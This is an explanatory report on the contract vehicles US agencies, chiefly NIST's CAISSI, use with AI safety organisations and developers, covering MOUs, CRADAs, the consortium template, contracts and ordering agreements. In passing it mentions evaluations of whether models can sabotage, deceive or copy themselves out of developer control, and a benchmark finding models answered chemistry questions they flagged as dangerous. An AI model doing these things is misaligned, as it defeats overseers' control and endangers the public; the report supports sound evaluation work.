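# Contract vehicles for government work with outside AI safety organisations

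## What a contract vehicle is and why agencies need one

A contract vehicle is the legal instrument a government agency uses to formalise work with an outside body. It may be a short memorandum with no budget or a five-year agreement to run a research centre. In AI safety, the outside body is often a safety organisation, a group (usually a nonprofit) that researches or tests the risks of AI systems. Agencies also sign agreements with developers, the companies that build those systems.

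If an agency wants a nonprofit to test whether a new AI model would help a novice make a chemical weapon, the agency's lawyers must decide before work starts whether the agency is buying a service, supporting research for the public's benefit, or cooperating with the nonprofit, with each covering its own expenses. That decision determines whether the agency can pay the nonprofit and whether it must hold a competition first. It also affects how much say the agency has over what the nonprofit publishes. A mistake can violate a federal statute even if no one has spent any money.

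### The agencies and the organisations

The US agency that deals most directly with AI testers is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. CAISSI began as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which would stay within NIST (NIST, 2025). The current name was in use by 12 October 2026, when it appeared in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). It reflects the federal government's adoption of "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", which Terrill reported in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (2026).

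NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's official page, lists among the centre's tasks making voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. That leaves classified evaluations to others. CAISSI is supposed to coordinate with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and with the intelligence agencies, which have their own resources. The energy department, for instance, sponsors most of the national laboratories.

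CAISSI's budget is too small to pay for much outside testing, which arguably helps to explain why so many of its known arrangements involve no payment. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million, made up of a $10 million appropriation and half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for technology upgrades across government. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives a base of $11.0 million, slightly above that appropriation, and records a request to raise it to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027. By Transformer's count, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a directorate of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has almost six times CAISSI's funding and more than three times its staff.

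The centre's position is also unsettled. No statute sets out its responsibilities. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, and NIST's own director took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In October Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. By November, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) added that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Transformer dates a halt to its model assessments to June, but NIST's page carries an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, so the halt may have come a little later or been partial. The people who negotiated an agreement with an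 outside partner may leave before it expires, and the partner would then have only the written terms to rely on.

Agencies look outside because independent testers can find problems that a developer's own staff miss or would rather not find. Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) argues this, citing fewer conflicts of interest and wider expertise, but concedes that building evaluations that measure what their makers intend remains very hard. The organisations vary. NIST announced that OpenMined, a charitable nonprofit, has signed a cooperative research agreement with the centre. Scale AI, which has the same type of agreement, is a company that sells testing infrastructure to government and business, so it is a safety organisation only in a loose sense. University groups do similar work. An evaluator that also earns money from developers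 has what procurement lawyers call an organisational conflict of interest, because its other work could bias its advice or give it an unfair advantage.

### Buying something or supporting something

For paid work, American law starts with the Federal Grant and Cooperative Agreement Act, which Congress passed in the 1970s to stop agencies from using contracts and grants interchangeably. The Act's principal-purpose test now appears in the United States Code's *Using Procurement Contracts and Grant and Cooperative Agreements* (2021). An agency must use a procurement contract when the main purpose is to acquire property or services for the government's "direct benefit or use". It must use a grant or cooperative agreement when the main purpose is to transfer something of value to the recipient to carry out a public purpose that federal law authorises.

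An agency awards a grant when it does not expect to be substantially involved in the work, and a cooperative agreement when it does.

If the agency wants the twenty-person nonprofit to find out how one particular model behaves, so that the agency can brief ministers or decide whether to deploy the model, it is buying a service, and a contract is the right instrument. If it wants the field to have better methods for testing chemical risks, which anyone may then use, it is supporting a public purpose. The nonprofit would then receive a grant if it designed those methods alone, or a cooperative agreement if it designed them with the agency's scientists. Its charitable status does not determine which instrument to use, since the Act's definition of a recipient covers charities and allows them to hold contracts as well as grants.

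Many projects have both purposes. A new benchmark, a standard test for AI models, may serve the agency this month and every other laboratory next year. The Act deals with this partly by counting only the *principal* purpose, and partly by permitting separate relationships for different parts of a jointly financed project. It also favours contracts, because an agency may choose one whenever it decides "in a specific instance" that a contract is appropriate, but has no matching freedom to choose a grant. The regulation on research contracts is stricter. *FAR Overhaul*, part of the current rewriting of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for ordinary government purchasing, states that agencies must use contracts only when the principal purpose is acquisition for the government's benefit. A cautious contracting officer who works from the regulation will probably see less room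 for choice than the statute allows.

A grant must also serve a public purpose that a law authorises. The principal-purpose test determines which instrument an agency should use, but it doesn't give the agency power to award money. CAISSI has no founding statute, so it would presumably have to rely on powers that Congress gave to NIST.

Several instruments fall outside this division. A memorandum of understanding (MOU) normally buys and transfers nothing, so the test hardly applies. A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) does transfer things of value, such as staff time and laboratory access, but its governing statute defines it to exclude procurement contracts and cooperative agreements. Unlike the similarly named cooperative agreement, a CRADA cannot provide federal money to the partner. Other transactions (OTs) can provide a great deal of money, but Congress has authorised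 certain agencies to make them as something other than a contract, grant or cooperative agreement, so most of the rules for those instruments do not apply.

### Free help and money not yet in hand

If a nonprofit with private donors offers to do the testing for free, the agency cannot simply accept. The Antideficiency Act, a set of spending controls that Congress began to enact in 1870, forbids agencies from accepting voluntary services except in emergencies that threaten life or property. The Congressional Research Service traces the Act to "coercive deficiencies", in which an agency overspent or used up its money early and so pressed Congress for more. Unpaid work creates a related risk because the volunteer may later bill the agency.

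The leading modern example is *Department of the Treasury--Acceptance of Voluntary Services* (2014), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress. Between February 2010 and April 2011, four people worked unpaid for the Treasury's international affairs office, three of them writing daily briefings on European financial markets. The Treasury never meant to pay them and argued that their oral waivers of payment were binding. GAO rejected this argument and found a violation. It held that, without other statutory authority, an agency may accept unpaid services only under a written agreement, made before the work begins, in which the person states that they expect no payment and expressly waives any future claim to it. Statements that Treasury employees wrote afterwards did not meet this requirement.

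Agencies can break the rule even when they act in good faith and under pressure. In early 2008, the Food and Drug Administration faced a wave of severe allergic reactions to contaminated heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and accepted free help from outside scientists. GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2010) concluded that the response helped protect public health, but that the agency lacked controls it needed for working with outsiders. An AI agency that calls a friendly evaluator during an incident could easily make the same mistake.

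An agency can lawfully accept free work in several ways, the simplest of which is to obtain a written waiver of payment. It can also sign a no-cost contract, under which it owes nothing and the contractor expects nothing from it. GAO's *No-Cost Contracts for Event Planning Services* (2007) upheld one for planning conferences as valid and binding. A CRADA is authorised by its own statute, which allows a partner to contribute services to joint research. No such statute covers MOUs, so an agency would be wise to obtain a waiver too if a nonprofit will test models for it under an MOU alone. Even then, GAO's decision warns that a waiver settles only whether the agency owes payment. The agency must still avoid conflicts of interest and keep for its own employees any function that only government may perform.

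Under the same Act, as GAO summarises it, an agency may not commit the government to pay before Congress has appropriated the money, unless another law allows it. The rule matters in December 2026 because Congress has not settled funding for fiscal 2027, and the stopgap law that keeps agencies running expires on 11 December, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. The rule is also why one award can have two very different figures. The ceiling is the most the award may ever reach, and the obligation is the money the agency has committed so far. A small nonprofit that hires staff in the expectation of receiving the full ceiling bears the risk that the agency will commit less.

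### Five questions and the instruments they apply to

Five questions cover most of what matters in any of these instruments. Can one party pay the other, and if so, which one pays? What may the parties share, e.g., unreleased models, classified findings or test questions? Who may publish? Who owns the results, including the data, software and inventions? How does the arrangement end?

The answers affect one another. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) quotes Max Fenkell, Scale AI's head of policy, on the need for governments to have tests that models have never seen, because models learn and "overfit" to widely distributed ones. A nonprofit that publishes every question to prove its independence may therefore spoil the test for the agency. If an agency's leadership or priorities change and it ends the contract, the notice period may decide whether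 the nonprofit can pay its staff.

| Instrument | Definition | Can the agency pay the outside body? |
|---|---|---|
| Memorandum of understanding (MOU) | A written statement of how two parties intend to cooperate | Normally no |
| Cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) | An agreement under 15 U.S.C. 3710a in which a federal laboratory may share staff, facilities and data | No, though the partner may pay the laboratory |
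| No-cost contract | A binding contract that creates no financial liability for the agency | No |
| Procurement contract | A purchase for the government's own use, ordinarily under the FAR | Yes |
| Basic ordering agreement (BOA) | Terms agreed in advance for later orders | Only once it places an order |
| Grant | An award that supports a public purpose, without substantial agency involvement | Yes |
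| Cooperative agreement | An award that supports a public purpose, in which the agency takes a substantial part in the work | Yes |
| Other transaction (OT) | An agreement under special statutory authority, free of most contract and grant rules | Yes, within that authority |
| Federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) | A centre that a university, nonprofit or firm runs under a long-term agreement with a sponsoring agency | Yes |

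### Where the positions part

Supporters of unpaid agreements argue that an MOU or a CRADA lets the two sides start sharing people and data early and keeps the nonprofit off the government's payroll. Supporters of ordinary contracts and grants reply that serious testing costs money, and that familiar competition and audit rules make the spending legitimate. Supporters of OTs argue that an agency can fit the terms to the work and so attract organisations that would never sign a standard government contract. Others want a dedicated research centre that could hold sensitive information for years and would have no products to sell. Still others would rather build up the government's own testing staff, or pass the money through a funding body at arm's length from the agencies.

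They disagree most sharply about national-security work, where an outside tester may need access to secrets that a loose agreement cannot protect. They also disagree about whether a nonprofit can depend on an agency for money or access and still criticise it in public. Finally, they disagree about how much competition, disclosure and audit a government may reasonably give up to start sooner.

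## The case for unpaid agreements

An unpaid agreement suits an agency that has little money and wants to start soon, because it requires no appropriation for the partner and no bidding round. The partner can leave without having to replace government income, and supporters see this freedom as the main attraction for a safety organisation. A nonprofit funded by donations can tell an agency that its test is badly designed without risking the loss of a government payment. The agency may also get to see models and methods that it could not afford to buy, or that their owners would never have sold.

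MOUs and CRADAs both let government work with outside organisations without paying them, but a CRADA is authorised by statute, while an MOU usually depends on little more than the goodwill of its signatories.

### What an MOU binds

An MOU records what each side intends to do. Suppose a small nonprofit signs one with an agency, saying that the agency will explain which chemical threats worry it and the nonprofit will write tests for them. If the nonprofit's only chemist resigns and the tests stop, or if the agency loses interest, the other side normally has no legal remedy.

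A document headed "memorandum" can still contain binding promises if both sides clearly meant to make them, because lawyers look at the wording rather than the title. The usual example is confidentiality, which parties often put in a separate, binding non-disclosure agreement while leaving the MOU itself non-binding.

An MOU gives an agency no new power to spend money, and it does not exempt the agency's files from the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone may request federal records.

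### The agreements with developers

The best-known unpaid agreements in AI safety are with developers. On 29 August 2024, the U.S. AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) announced MOUs with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each MOU set up a framework for the institute to access the company's major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also research together how to measure and reduce risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

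On 5 May 2026 the centre announced further agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so evaluators could measure what a model can do, not only what it does with its safeguards in place. Experts from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed for testing in classified settings. NIST does not break down the figure of 40, and it may include models that needed no developer's cooperation, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Even so, this is the best evidence for the loose form of agreement, because several companies evidently took the risk of lending out models without safeguards even though they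 were not paid.

The older MOUs also survived a change of administration. In 2024 the institute had tied them to President Biden's executive order on AI and to voluntary commitments that developers had made to his White House. By May 2026 the parties had renegotiated them to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and President Trump's AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quotes a spokesperson saying that both partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". (NIST calls the three newer arrangements "agreements", so they may not be MOUs.) Supporters can fairly count this in favour of the instrument, since an agreement with few commitments is easy to rewrite when the government's priorities change. The renegotiation also shows that the original wording gave little protection, since a company that had signed because of the 2024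 priorities would have had to accept the new ones or leave.

MOUs with safety organisations are much harder to find. CAISSI does not appear to have announced one with any nonprofit. Korea's AI Safety Institute signed an MOU with an outside evaluator in October 2025, but that evaluator, Scale AI, is a company (Scale AI, 2025). One likely reason is that a developer can decide alone who sees its model. A nonprofit offers skill and usually wants access to other organisations' models in return, which the agency cannot give unless the developers agree.

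The centre has also used an MOU within government, signing one in March 2026 with the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs central purchasing and shared services for federal agencies. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), the agreement covers USAi, a secure platform on which agencies can try out and adopt AI systems. The centre supplies testing tools and advice on method, and the two will write guidelines and checklists that other agencies can use, according to GSA. An MOU seems to suit this arrangement because both parties belong to the executive branch and are unlikely to want to sue each other. Safety organisations have an indirect interest in the result, because a testing method included in those checklists could influence what many agencies buy, even if its inventors have no agreement with the government.

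### The CRADA statute

Congress created the CRADA in 1986, largely to help inventions move from federal laboratories into commercial use. Under the U.S. Code, an agency may let the director of a laboratory it operates sign a CRADA with almost any outside body, including companies, universities, foundations and nonprofits. Both sides may contribute staff, facilities and intellectual property, but only the outside partner may contribute money.

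The laboratory may use a partner's money to hire people for the joint project, and these hires do not count towards the agency's staff limits. This could be valuable for a centre as small as CAISSI, but it could also be awkward, since a developer might end up paying the people who examine its models. The statute requires agencies to review their conduct rules for employees who might have a conflict of interest, such as when a former employee negotiates a CRADA with the agency. It has no equivalent rule for organisational conflicts on the partner's side.

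Much of the case for speed is that the statute sets no bidding procedure. The laboratory director chooses the partners, giving special consideration to small businesses and preference to firms in the United States that agree to manufacture there. The head of the agency may reserve the right to reject or change an agreement within 30 days of receiving it, but must explain the decision in writing. The statute does not limit how long the two sides may negotiate before the agreement reaches the agency head.

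A developer will probably care most about secrecy. The statute bars the government from disclosing trade secrets, or confidential commercial or financial information, that it obtains from the partner during the work. It also lets the laboratory protect results of the joint research that would have counted as confidential business information if they had come from the partner. This protection can last up to five years and covers requests under the Freedom of Information Act.

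The second step fills a gap in the Act's ordinary exemption for business secrets, which covers information that the government obtains from an outsider and so would not obviously cover a discovery by the government's own scientists. For example, a NIST researcher might find a reliable way to strip the safeguards from an unreleased model. Under an MOU, the agency would need some other exemption to withhold the file if a journalist asked for it. Under a CRADA, it could argue that the finding would have been the developer's commercial secret and withhold it for five years. Since 2021, agencies have been able to extend the protection to as long as 30 years for information, such as nuclear technology, that could take that long to reach the market.

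These rules fit a nonprofit less well. Its unpublished test questions may be its most valuable possession, but an organisation that sells nothing may have more trouble showing that they are "commercial". It may also want the public to see the findings that the developer and the laboratory would prefer to protect. The statute allows the laboratory to protect results but does not require it to, so a nonprofit should settle whether they will be protected before it signs. Outsiders may never learn what was agreed, because the statute requires agencies to keep a record of their CRADAs but not to publish it.

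### The consortium template, clause by clause

The most widely used CRADA in AI safety is the one NIST wrote for its AI Safety Institute Consortium. In a Federal Register notice (2023), NIST invited organisations to apply and said that successful applicants would receive a template to sign. The consortium had about 200 members when it began work in early 2024. Using a single form saved a great deal of negotiation and gave small charities the same terms as large companies.

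The template starts from the statutory rule that NIST gives no funds to members. Each member pays NIST $1,000 a year. The fee would deter few organisations, but the staff time might deter more. If a researcher costs a nonprofit $150,000 a year, lending her to the consortium for one day a week costs $30,000.

NIST has final authority. With hundreds of members, someone has to decide, and few safety organisations would rather it were a developer. A member that thinks a proposed test is too easy can object in a working group but cannot force a change.

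The publication clauses are the most restrictive for a research organisation. Members must hold back their results until NIST has published, and the template also provides for a 30-day review. Most research can tolerate a month's review, but the hold is a heavier burden because its length depends on NIST. If NIST publishes late or loses interest in a topic, a nonprofit may have finished work that it cannot release. The risk is real now that CAISSI has reportedly stopped publishing its own research, although the consortium is a separate body within NIST and may not do the same.

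Members give their inventions to the public, whereas the statute normally lets a partner keep title to anything its own employees invent and gives the government a free licence. Most safety nonprofits would probably welcome this change, since no member can patent a testing method and then charge the others for it. But it also gives a company with valuable methods a reason not to share them.

The template also contains an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses if the work leads to a claim. A large developer can absorb that risk, but a nonprofit with a few months of reserves may not be able to, and would be wise to show the clause to its insurer.

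A member can leave with 30 days' notice. Supporters praise this easy exit, which lets a nonprofit leave quickly if it objects to a change of direction. The agreement can also end if a member comes under foreign control. That clause could matter to a safety organisation that merges with a group abroad, but it cannot be a general ban on foreign organisations, because NIST now encourages organisations outside the United States to apply and screens them first.

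Article 4.6 deals with national security. Under the 2026 notice that relaunched the consortium, any national-security research would take place in separate groups, and NIST alone would decide which members could join them, according to a summary in PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026). Signing the template therefore admits an organisation to the consortium but does not entitle it to take part in the most sensitive work.

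### What became of the consortium

The consortium grew to more than 280 organisations, but it is hard to establish what they did. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported in May 2026 that NIST had released no records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. Members may have done some useful work in private, but a safety organisation that gave the consortium two years of staff time would have had little to show its donors.

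On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed its AI safety consortium the NIST AI Consortium and widened its purpose to measurement, innovation and adoption. NIST announced that existing members had to sign an amendment but did not have to reapply. Six task groups would do the work. One drafts testing standards and another writes templates for documenting AI systems. A third, with the intelligence community's research agency IARPA, looks for ways to stop language models from leaking sensitive information or reasoning badly. NIST also restarted a group on chemical and biological security from the consortium's first period, so the consortium still has a safety agenda, though a smaller one.

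NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, dated late July, anticipated that activity would resume "in earnest" in August 2026. They mention no membership fee, and it is unclear whether the $1,000 charge survived the amendment. By October, NIST was inviting members to help build a measurement science for "super intelligence". The official estimate for completing the letter of interest is about five minutes, and NIST takes complete letters in the order they arrive, but it expects to review applications only about twice a year and screens each applicant before offering a CRADA. The organisation's agreement must name everyone who takes part, even informally, and a new team member cannot take part until NIST returns a signed amendment.

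The amendment also restricts speech. Members may describe the consortium publicly only in one approved paragraph, and NIST warns that it will take "appropriate action" against anyone who goes further. They may repost NIST's announcements, but they must send NIST drafts of opinion articles for clearance. Part of the motive is ordinary caution about companies advertising a government endorsement. The approved paragraph states that NIST does not evaluate commercial products, and NIST's template for its cybersecurity consortia has almost the same sentence. But the rule also stops a nonprofit from writing, without permission, that a task group is measuring the wrong thing. That is a lot to ask of an unpaid member, and it weakens the claim that self-funded organisations stay free to criticise.

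### Two CRADAs in use

An agreement between two parties can avoid some of these problems, because each side negotiates for itself. OpenMined appears to be the only nonprofit the centre has announced such an agreement with. It develops open-source software that lets organisations compute on one another's data without handing it over. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced the agreement on 27 March. It covers research into evaluating AI systems when the model, the data or the test questions must stay confidential.

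OpenMined contributes its software, chiefly a tool called PySyft. ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations* explains that PySyft lets researchers analyse non-public information without seeing or copying it. The researcher sends code to the computer where the data sits, the owner approves it, and only the answer comes back. This could make AI testing possible when the developer will not release its model and the evaluator will not release its questions. The centre contributes measurement expertise and a route into official guidance, since NIST intends the findings to inform voluntary standards.

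This is close to an ideal subject for a CRADA. Both sides want the method to exist, neither is really buying anything from the other, and the nonprofit's software becomes more useful if NIST recognises the approach in its standards. It is hard to judge whether the collaboration has produced anything, because the announcement set no timetable and the centre has been silent since the summer.

Scale AI's agreement has run for longer and has a published result. When Scale and the institute announced it in February 2025, FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* described the company as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on the institute's behalf. The two would develop tests together, possibly in areas such as mathematics, reasoning and coding. Scale said developers of any size could then have it test their models once and, if they wished, share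 the results with safety institutes around the world.

The first benchmark, on chemistry, came out about twenty months later, on 28 October 2026. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) presents it as a test of requests that could serve either legitimate research or harm. Chemistry experts wrote 600 questions on matters such as synthesis and purification, and evaluators with doctoral-level expertise reviewed them. Scale then tested more than 30 models, which answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average, with the best reaching about 67%. In a separate comparison, people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored around 32% alone and around 48% with a model's help. Models often identified a question as potentially dangerous and answered it anyway. Sehwag told FedScoop that the team wanted to know how much help a novice could get, but the comparison leaves that question largely open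 because people with chemistry degrees are hardly novices.

Scale supplied most of the labour. Government specialists shaped the benchmark's scope and question categories, and the government chose chemistry when Scale asked which national-security field to start with, as Scale's Max Fenkell told FedScoop. An evaluator working alone would have had trouble getting that advice, because outsiders do not usually know which chemical risks officials take most seriously. The government got a new test without paying its partner under the agreement.

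However, twenty months is a long time in this field, which counts against the claim that unpaid agreements are quick. They are quick to sign, but the work then has to compete for staff with the partner's other projects, and an agency that pays nothing has little standing to demand a delivery date. The institute's change of name and mission in June 2025 may also have slowed the work.

### Who can afford to work unpaid

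Organisations take unpaid work when they expect to gain something else from it. A developer may gain goodwill and some influence over future standards. Scale sells testing, so a public role as the government's evaluator has commercial value for it. It had already won a one-year Defense Department contract in 2024 to devise a way of testing large language models, which suggests that the same kind of work can be unpaid for one agency and paid for another. A nonprofit can't expect such sales, so it needs donors to pay for its time, and a university group needs an outside grant.

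An agency that relies on unpaid agreements will hear more from developers, commercial evaluators and the few nonprofits with generous backers than from, say, a three-person group that knows more than anyone about one type of failure but has to spend its time on funded projects. The agency may not notice this skew, because it receives no applications from the groups that are missing.

Supporters reasonably reply that an agency need not choose between paid and unpaid agreements. The CRADA statute expressly preserves an agency's other powers. An agency could therefore sign a CRADA to share data and facilities with a nonprofit and pay it for other work through a contract or a grant, provided that it keeps the two apart. On this view, an unpaid agreement is a cheap way for organisations that are new to each other to find out whether they work well together. Even Scale AI, which has benefited from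 its CRADA, argues that the government should "commission evaluations" in the highest-risk fields before a crisis arrives. Scale AI would profit from such commissions, so its advice is not neutral, but it does suggest that one of the centre's main unpaid partners would not want all such work to be unpaid.

The objection rules out unpaid agreements as an agency's only instrument, but it is much weaker against using them as a first step or to gain access to things that money would not buy.

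### Agreements that can lapse

Critics also object that voluntary agreements can end. So far the agreements with developers have held up better than one might have expected. Those with Anthropic and OpenAI continued under a president with different priorities, and three more developers joined. The consortium dropped out of public view and then came back.

The people involved have not lasted as long. In spring 2026 the centre lost one director, Collin Burns, after four days, and his successor left in July. Under an MOU, a newcomer has little reason to honour an unwritten understanding.

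A third party can also interrupt the access. According to a Telegraph report relayed by The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), at some point before October 2026 the Trump administration asked American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, not to share new models with UK AISI before release, then reversed the request. Two years earlier, the American institute had announced that it would work closely with the British one on feedback to those two companies. When access is voluntary, a government with influence over the company can ask it to stop without changing any law.

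Secrecy makes such changes harder to follow. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it had not released the framework when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared the following month. A safety organisation cannot easily plan around government testing if it does not know what developers have been asked to provide.

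Supporters would answer that a binding duty to share models requires legislation, and that an agency cannot wait for Congress while developers release new systems every few months. That seems right, and many developers would also have refused a stricter agreement, leaving the centre with fewer models to test. But a partner that can leave with a month's notice, or none, may do so just when a test result is about to embarrass it. A nonprofit can reduce this risk a little by agreeing at the outset which findings it may publish and which data it may keep if the other side leaves early.

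## The case for ordinary contracts and grants in the United States

An ordinary contract pays a safety organisation for its work, so the organisation can hire people and the agency can insist on a delivery date, which it can hardly do with an unpaid partner. A grant also provides money, but gives the agency less say over what the recipient produces. Published rules govern both, and any qualified organisation can usually compete for them.

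The case for ordinary contracts and grants is strongest for groups that unpaid agreements tend to leave out. Three biologists with a good idea for a test and no wealthy donor cannot afford to work unpaid for a year, but they can quote a price for the work. They don't need to know anyone at the agency, because it has to advertise the opportunity. Outsiders can also see who won and roughly how much the government has spent, whereas an agency may keep the terms of a CRADA private.

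The published rules are changing, however. In 2025 agencies began to replace parts of the FAR with interim texts, which virtually all agencies have adopted, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*. Formal rulemaking followed in June 2026. The White House budget office said the aim was to help agencies "deliver capability faster" (OMB, 2026). A second batch of proposals in September covered research contracting, and Wiley expected a final batch before the end of the year (*FAR Overhaul Rulemaking*, 2026). A small organisation relying on a 2024 guide may therefore look up the wrong section or limit.

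### How an agency buys research

An agency starts with market research to find out who could do the work and what it might cost. In March 2025, for example, NIST (2025) posted a "sources sought" notice for tests of how well AI models can write software and do AI research. NIST also wanted to measure whether models could use sabotage or deception, or copy themselves out of their developer's control. Respondents had ten days and at most fifteen pages to show that they had evaluated advanced models before. Experience of only using AI systems did not count, which favoured specialist safety groups over general consultancies.

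A reply to such a notice wins no money, but it may affect who can bid later. The agency uses the replies to refine its requirements and to decide whether to reserve the competition for small businesses. In February 2026, NIST was looking for companies to host open-weight models, which anyone can download, for the centre's evaluations. It was again considering a small-business restriction, Hansen reported for the trade publication MeriTalk.

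The agency then decides whether it is buying a commercial service or research and development. It can follow a shorter procedure for a service that the market already offers. Under Part 12 of the *FAR Overhaul*, an agency that expects to spend up to $9 million asks for quotations and then issues a purchase order. The limit rises to $15 million if the agency head determines that the purchase would help defend against a cyber, nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attack. Agencies may treat any purchase for that purpose as commercial. Tests of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen would arguably qualify, even if hardly anyone sells them.

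Research and development falls under Part 35. An agency that knows what it wants writes a work statement and sends it first to technically qualified organisations, though it must also provide it to others that appear qualified. If the agency knows the problem but not the solution, it can publish a broad agency announcement, which describes areas of research and invites different approaches. It must publicise the announcement at least once a year. Scientific reviewers write a report on each proposal but need not compare the proposals with one another. The agency then chooses according to technical merit, importance to its programmes, and available funds.

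A broad announcement probably suits a safety organisation with an unusual idea better, because the organisation can propose a test for a danger the agency has not considered. Under Part 35, officials should also be willing to discuss ideas that an organisation has developed with private money, and direct negotiation without competition may be appropriate in such cases. A nonprofit that has used donations to build a promising method could therefore approach an agency without waiting for an announcement.

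Price seldom decides who wins a research contract. Agencies should choose the organisation with the best ideas and the most expertise, as long as its capabilities do not exceed what the job requires. Contracting officers also consider management and past performance, and they check for unrealistically low cost estimates. In a commercial purchase, an officer usually needs to weigh only technical quality, price and past performance, and under the simplified procedures does not have to score the quotations. This saves time but relies heavily on one official's judgement, which a losing bidder may be able to challenge through a bid protest.

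Under the simplified procedures, the purchase order is the government's offer. A contract exists once the supplier accepts the order in writing or does a substantial part of the work. A nonprofit that starts work on the basis of an informal phone call may not yet have a contract.

Research contracts must require scientific and technical reports, which agencies should share with the rest of government and the private sector, subject to security and data rules. An agency that buys a test as a commercial service should specify in the order any reports it wants. The FAR's long-standing data clause gives the government unlimited rights in most data first produced under a contract. It also normally lets the contractor publish the data, unless the contract provides otherwise, as it probably would for test questions about nerve agents.

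### Orders that may never come

An agency often cannot predict how much testing it will need. In one month, developers may release three models that raise new biological concerns, and then release none for half a year. A basic ordering agreement (BOA) lets the agency settle the general terms, type of work and pricing method before it knows exactly what it will buy. When a need arises, the agency places an order on those terms, and each order is a separate contract.

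A basic ordering agreement (BOA) guarantees the outside organisation very little. Under the FAR's *16.703 Basic ordering agreements* (2026), a BOA "is not a contract" and must not imply that the government will place an order. The agency must also obtain competition before each order, so an organisation that has already competed for the agreement may have to compete again for the work. The contractor normally cannot begin until the two sides have agreed on a price, but in an emergency the agency can start the work under a ceiling price and settle the final price soon afterwards.

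An indefinite-quantity contract protects the supplier more than a basic ordering agreement (BOA) does, because the government must promise to buy a minimum amount. A BOA has no required minimum, which suits an agency with a small and uncertain budget.

### NIST's chemical and biological tests

NIST chose this instrument when its AI centre wanted tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It posted the request for quotations on 22 April 2025 and set a deadline of 9 May, according to NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025). It then amended the request four times, answering bidders' questions, changing the statement of work and extending the deadline to 17 June, which gave bidders eight weeks instead of two and a half. NIST published the questions and answers online, so small newcomers and large consultancies could read the same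 explanations.

NIST treated the tests as a commercial service and used simplified procedures, but with full and open competition and no preference for small businesses. It had not yet obtained the internal approvals that a presidential order on cost-cutting required, and it warned bidders that it might have to cancel, in which case it would not have paid them for the time spent on their quotations.

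On 14 August, NIST awarded agreements to five organisations: Battelle Memorial Institute, Deloitte Consulting, Frontier Design Group, SecureBio and Signature Science. SecureBio is a biosecurity nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Battelle is also a nonprofit, but a very large one that helps run several national laboratories. The agreements had a one-year base period starting on 18 August 2025, four one-year options and a total ceiling of $3 million.

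NIST took about sixteen weeks to go from the posted request to the awards, a respectable time for a new kind of purchase. The AI Safety Institute opened the competition, and its renamed successor completed it despite a change of policy. A small safety nonprofit won a place alongside Deloitte on the same published terms. On this evidence, ordinary purchasing is open to outsiders in practice.

The money was modest, though. The ceiling appears to be shared, which would allow an average of only $600,000 a year for all five organisations over five years. Federal Compass' *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA*, a commercial copy of federal spending data, showed one order to SecureBio as of December 2025. The order took effect on 17 October, almost six months after the original request, and NIST had obligated about $331,800, or 11% of the ceiling. If a researcher costs $150,000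 a year, that would pay for about two researchers for a year, with little left for laboratory work.

SecureBio does not seem to have received more since then. In May 2026 another commercial database, Sweetspot's *SECUREBIO INC*, still listed a single federal award of $331,800. Both databases may lag behind the official record, and neither describes what SecureBio delivered. The base year ended in August 2026, and it is unclear whether NIST exercised the first option.

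The other four organisations may also have received orders. Signature Science (2025) announced its selection that October and described what it could offer, including laboratory studies of how much an AI model helps a novice do expert work. It did not announce an order. A place on the list has some value as a credential, but it provides no income without an order.

### The cyber tests that a newcomer could not bid for

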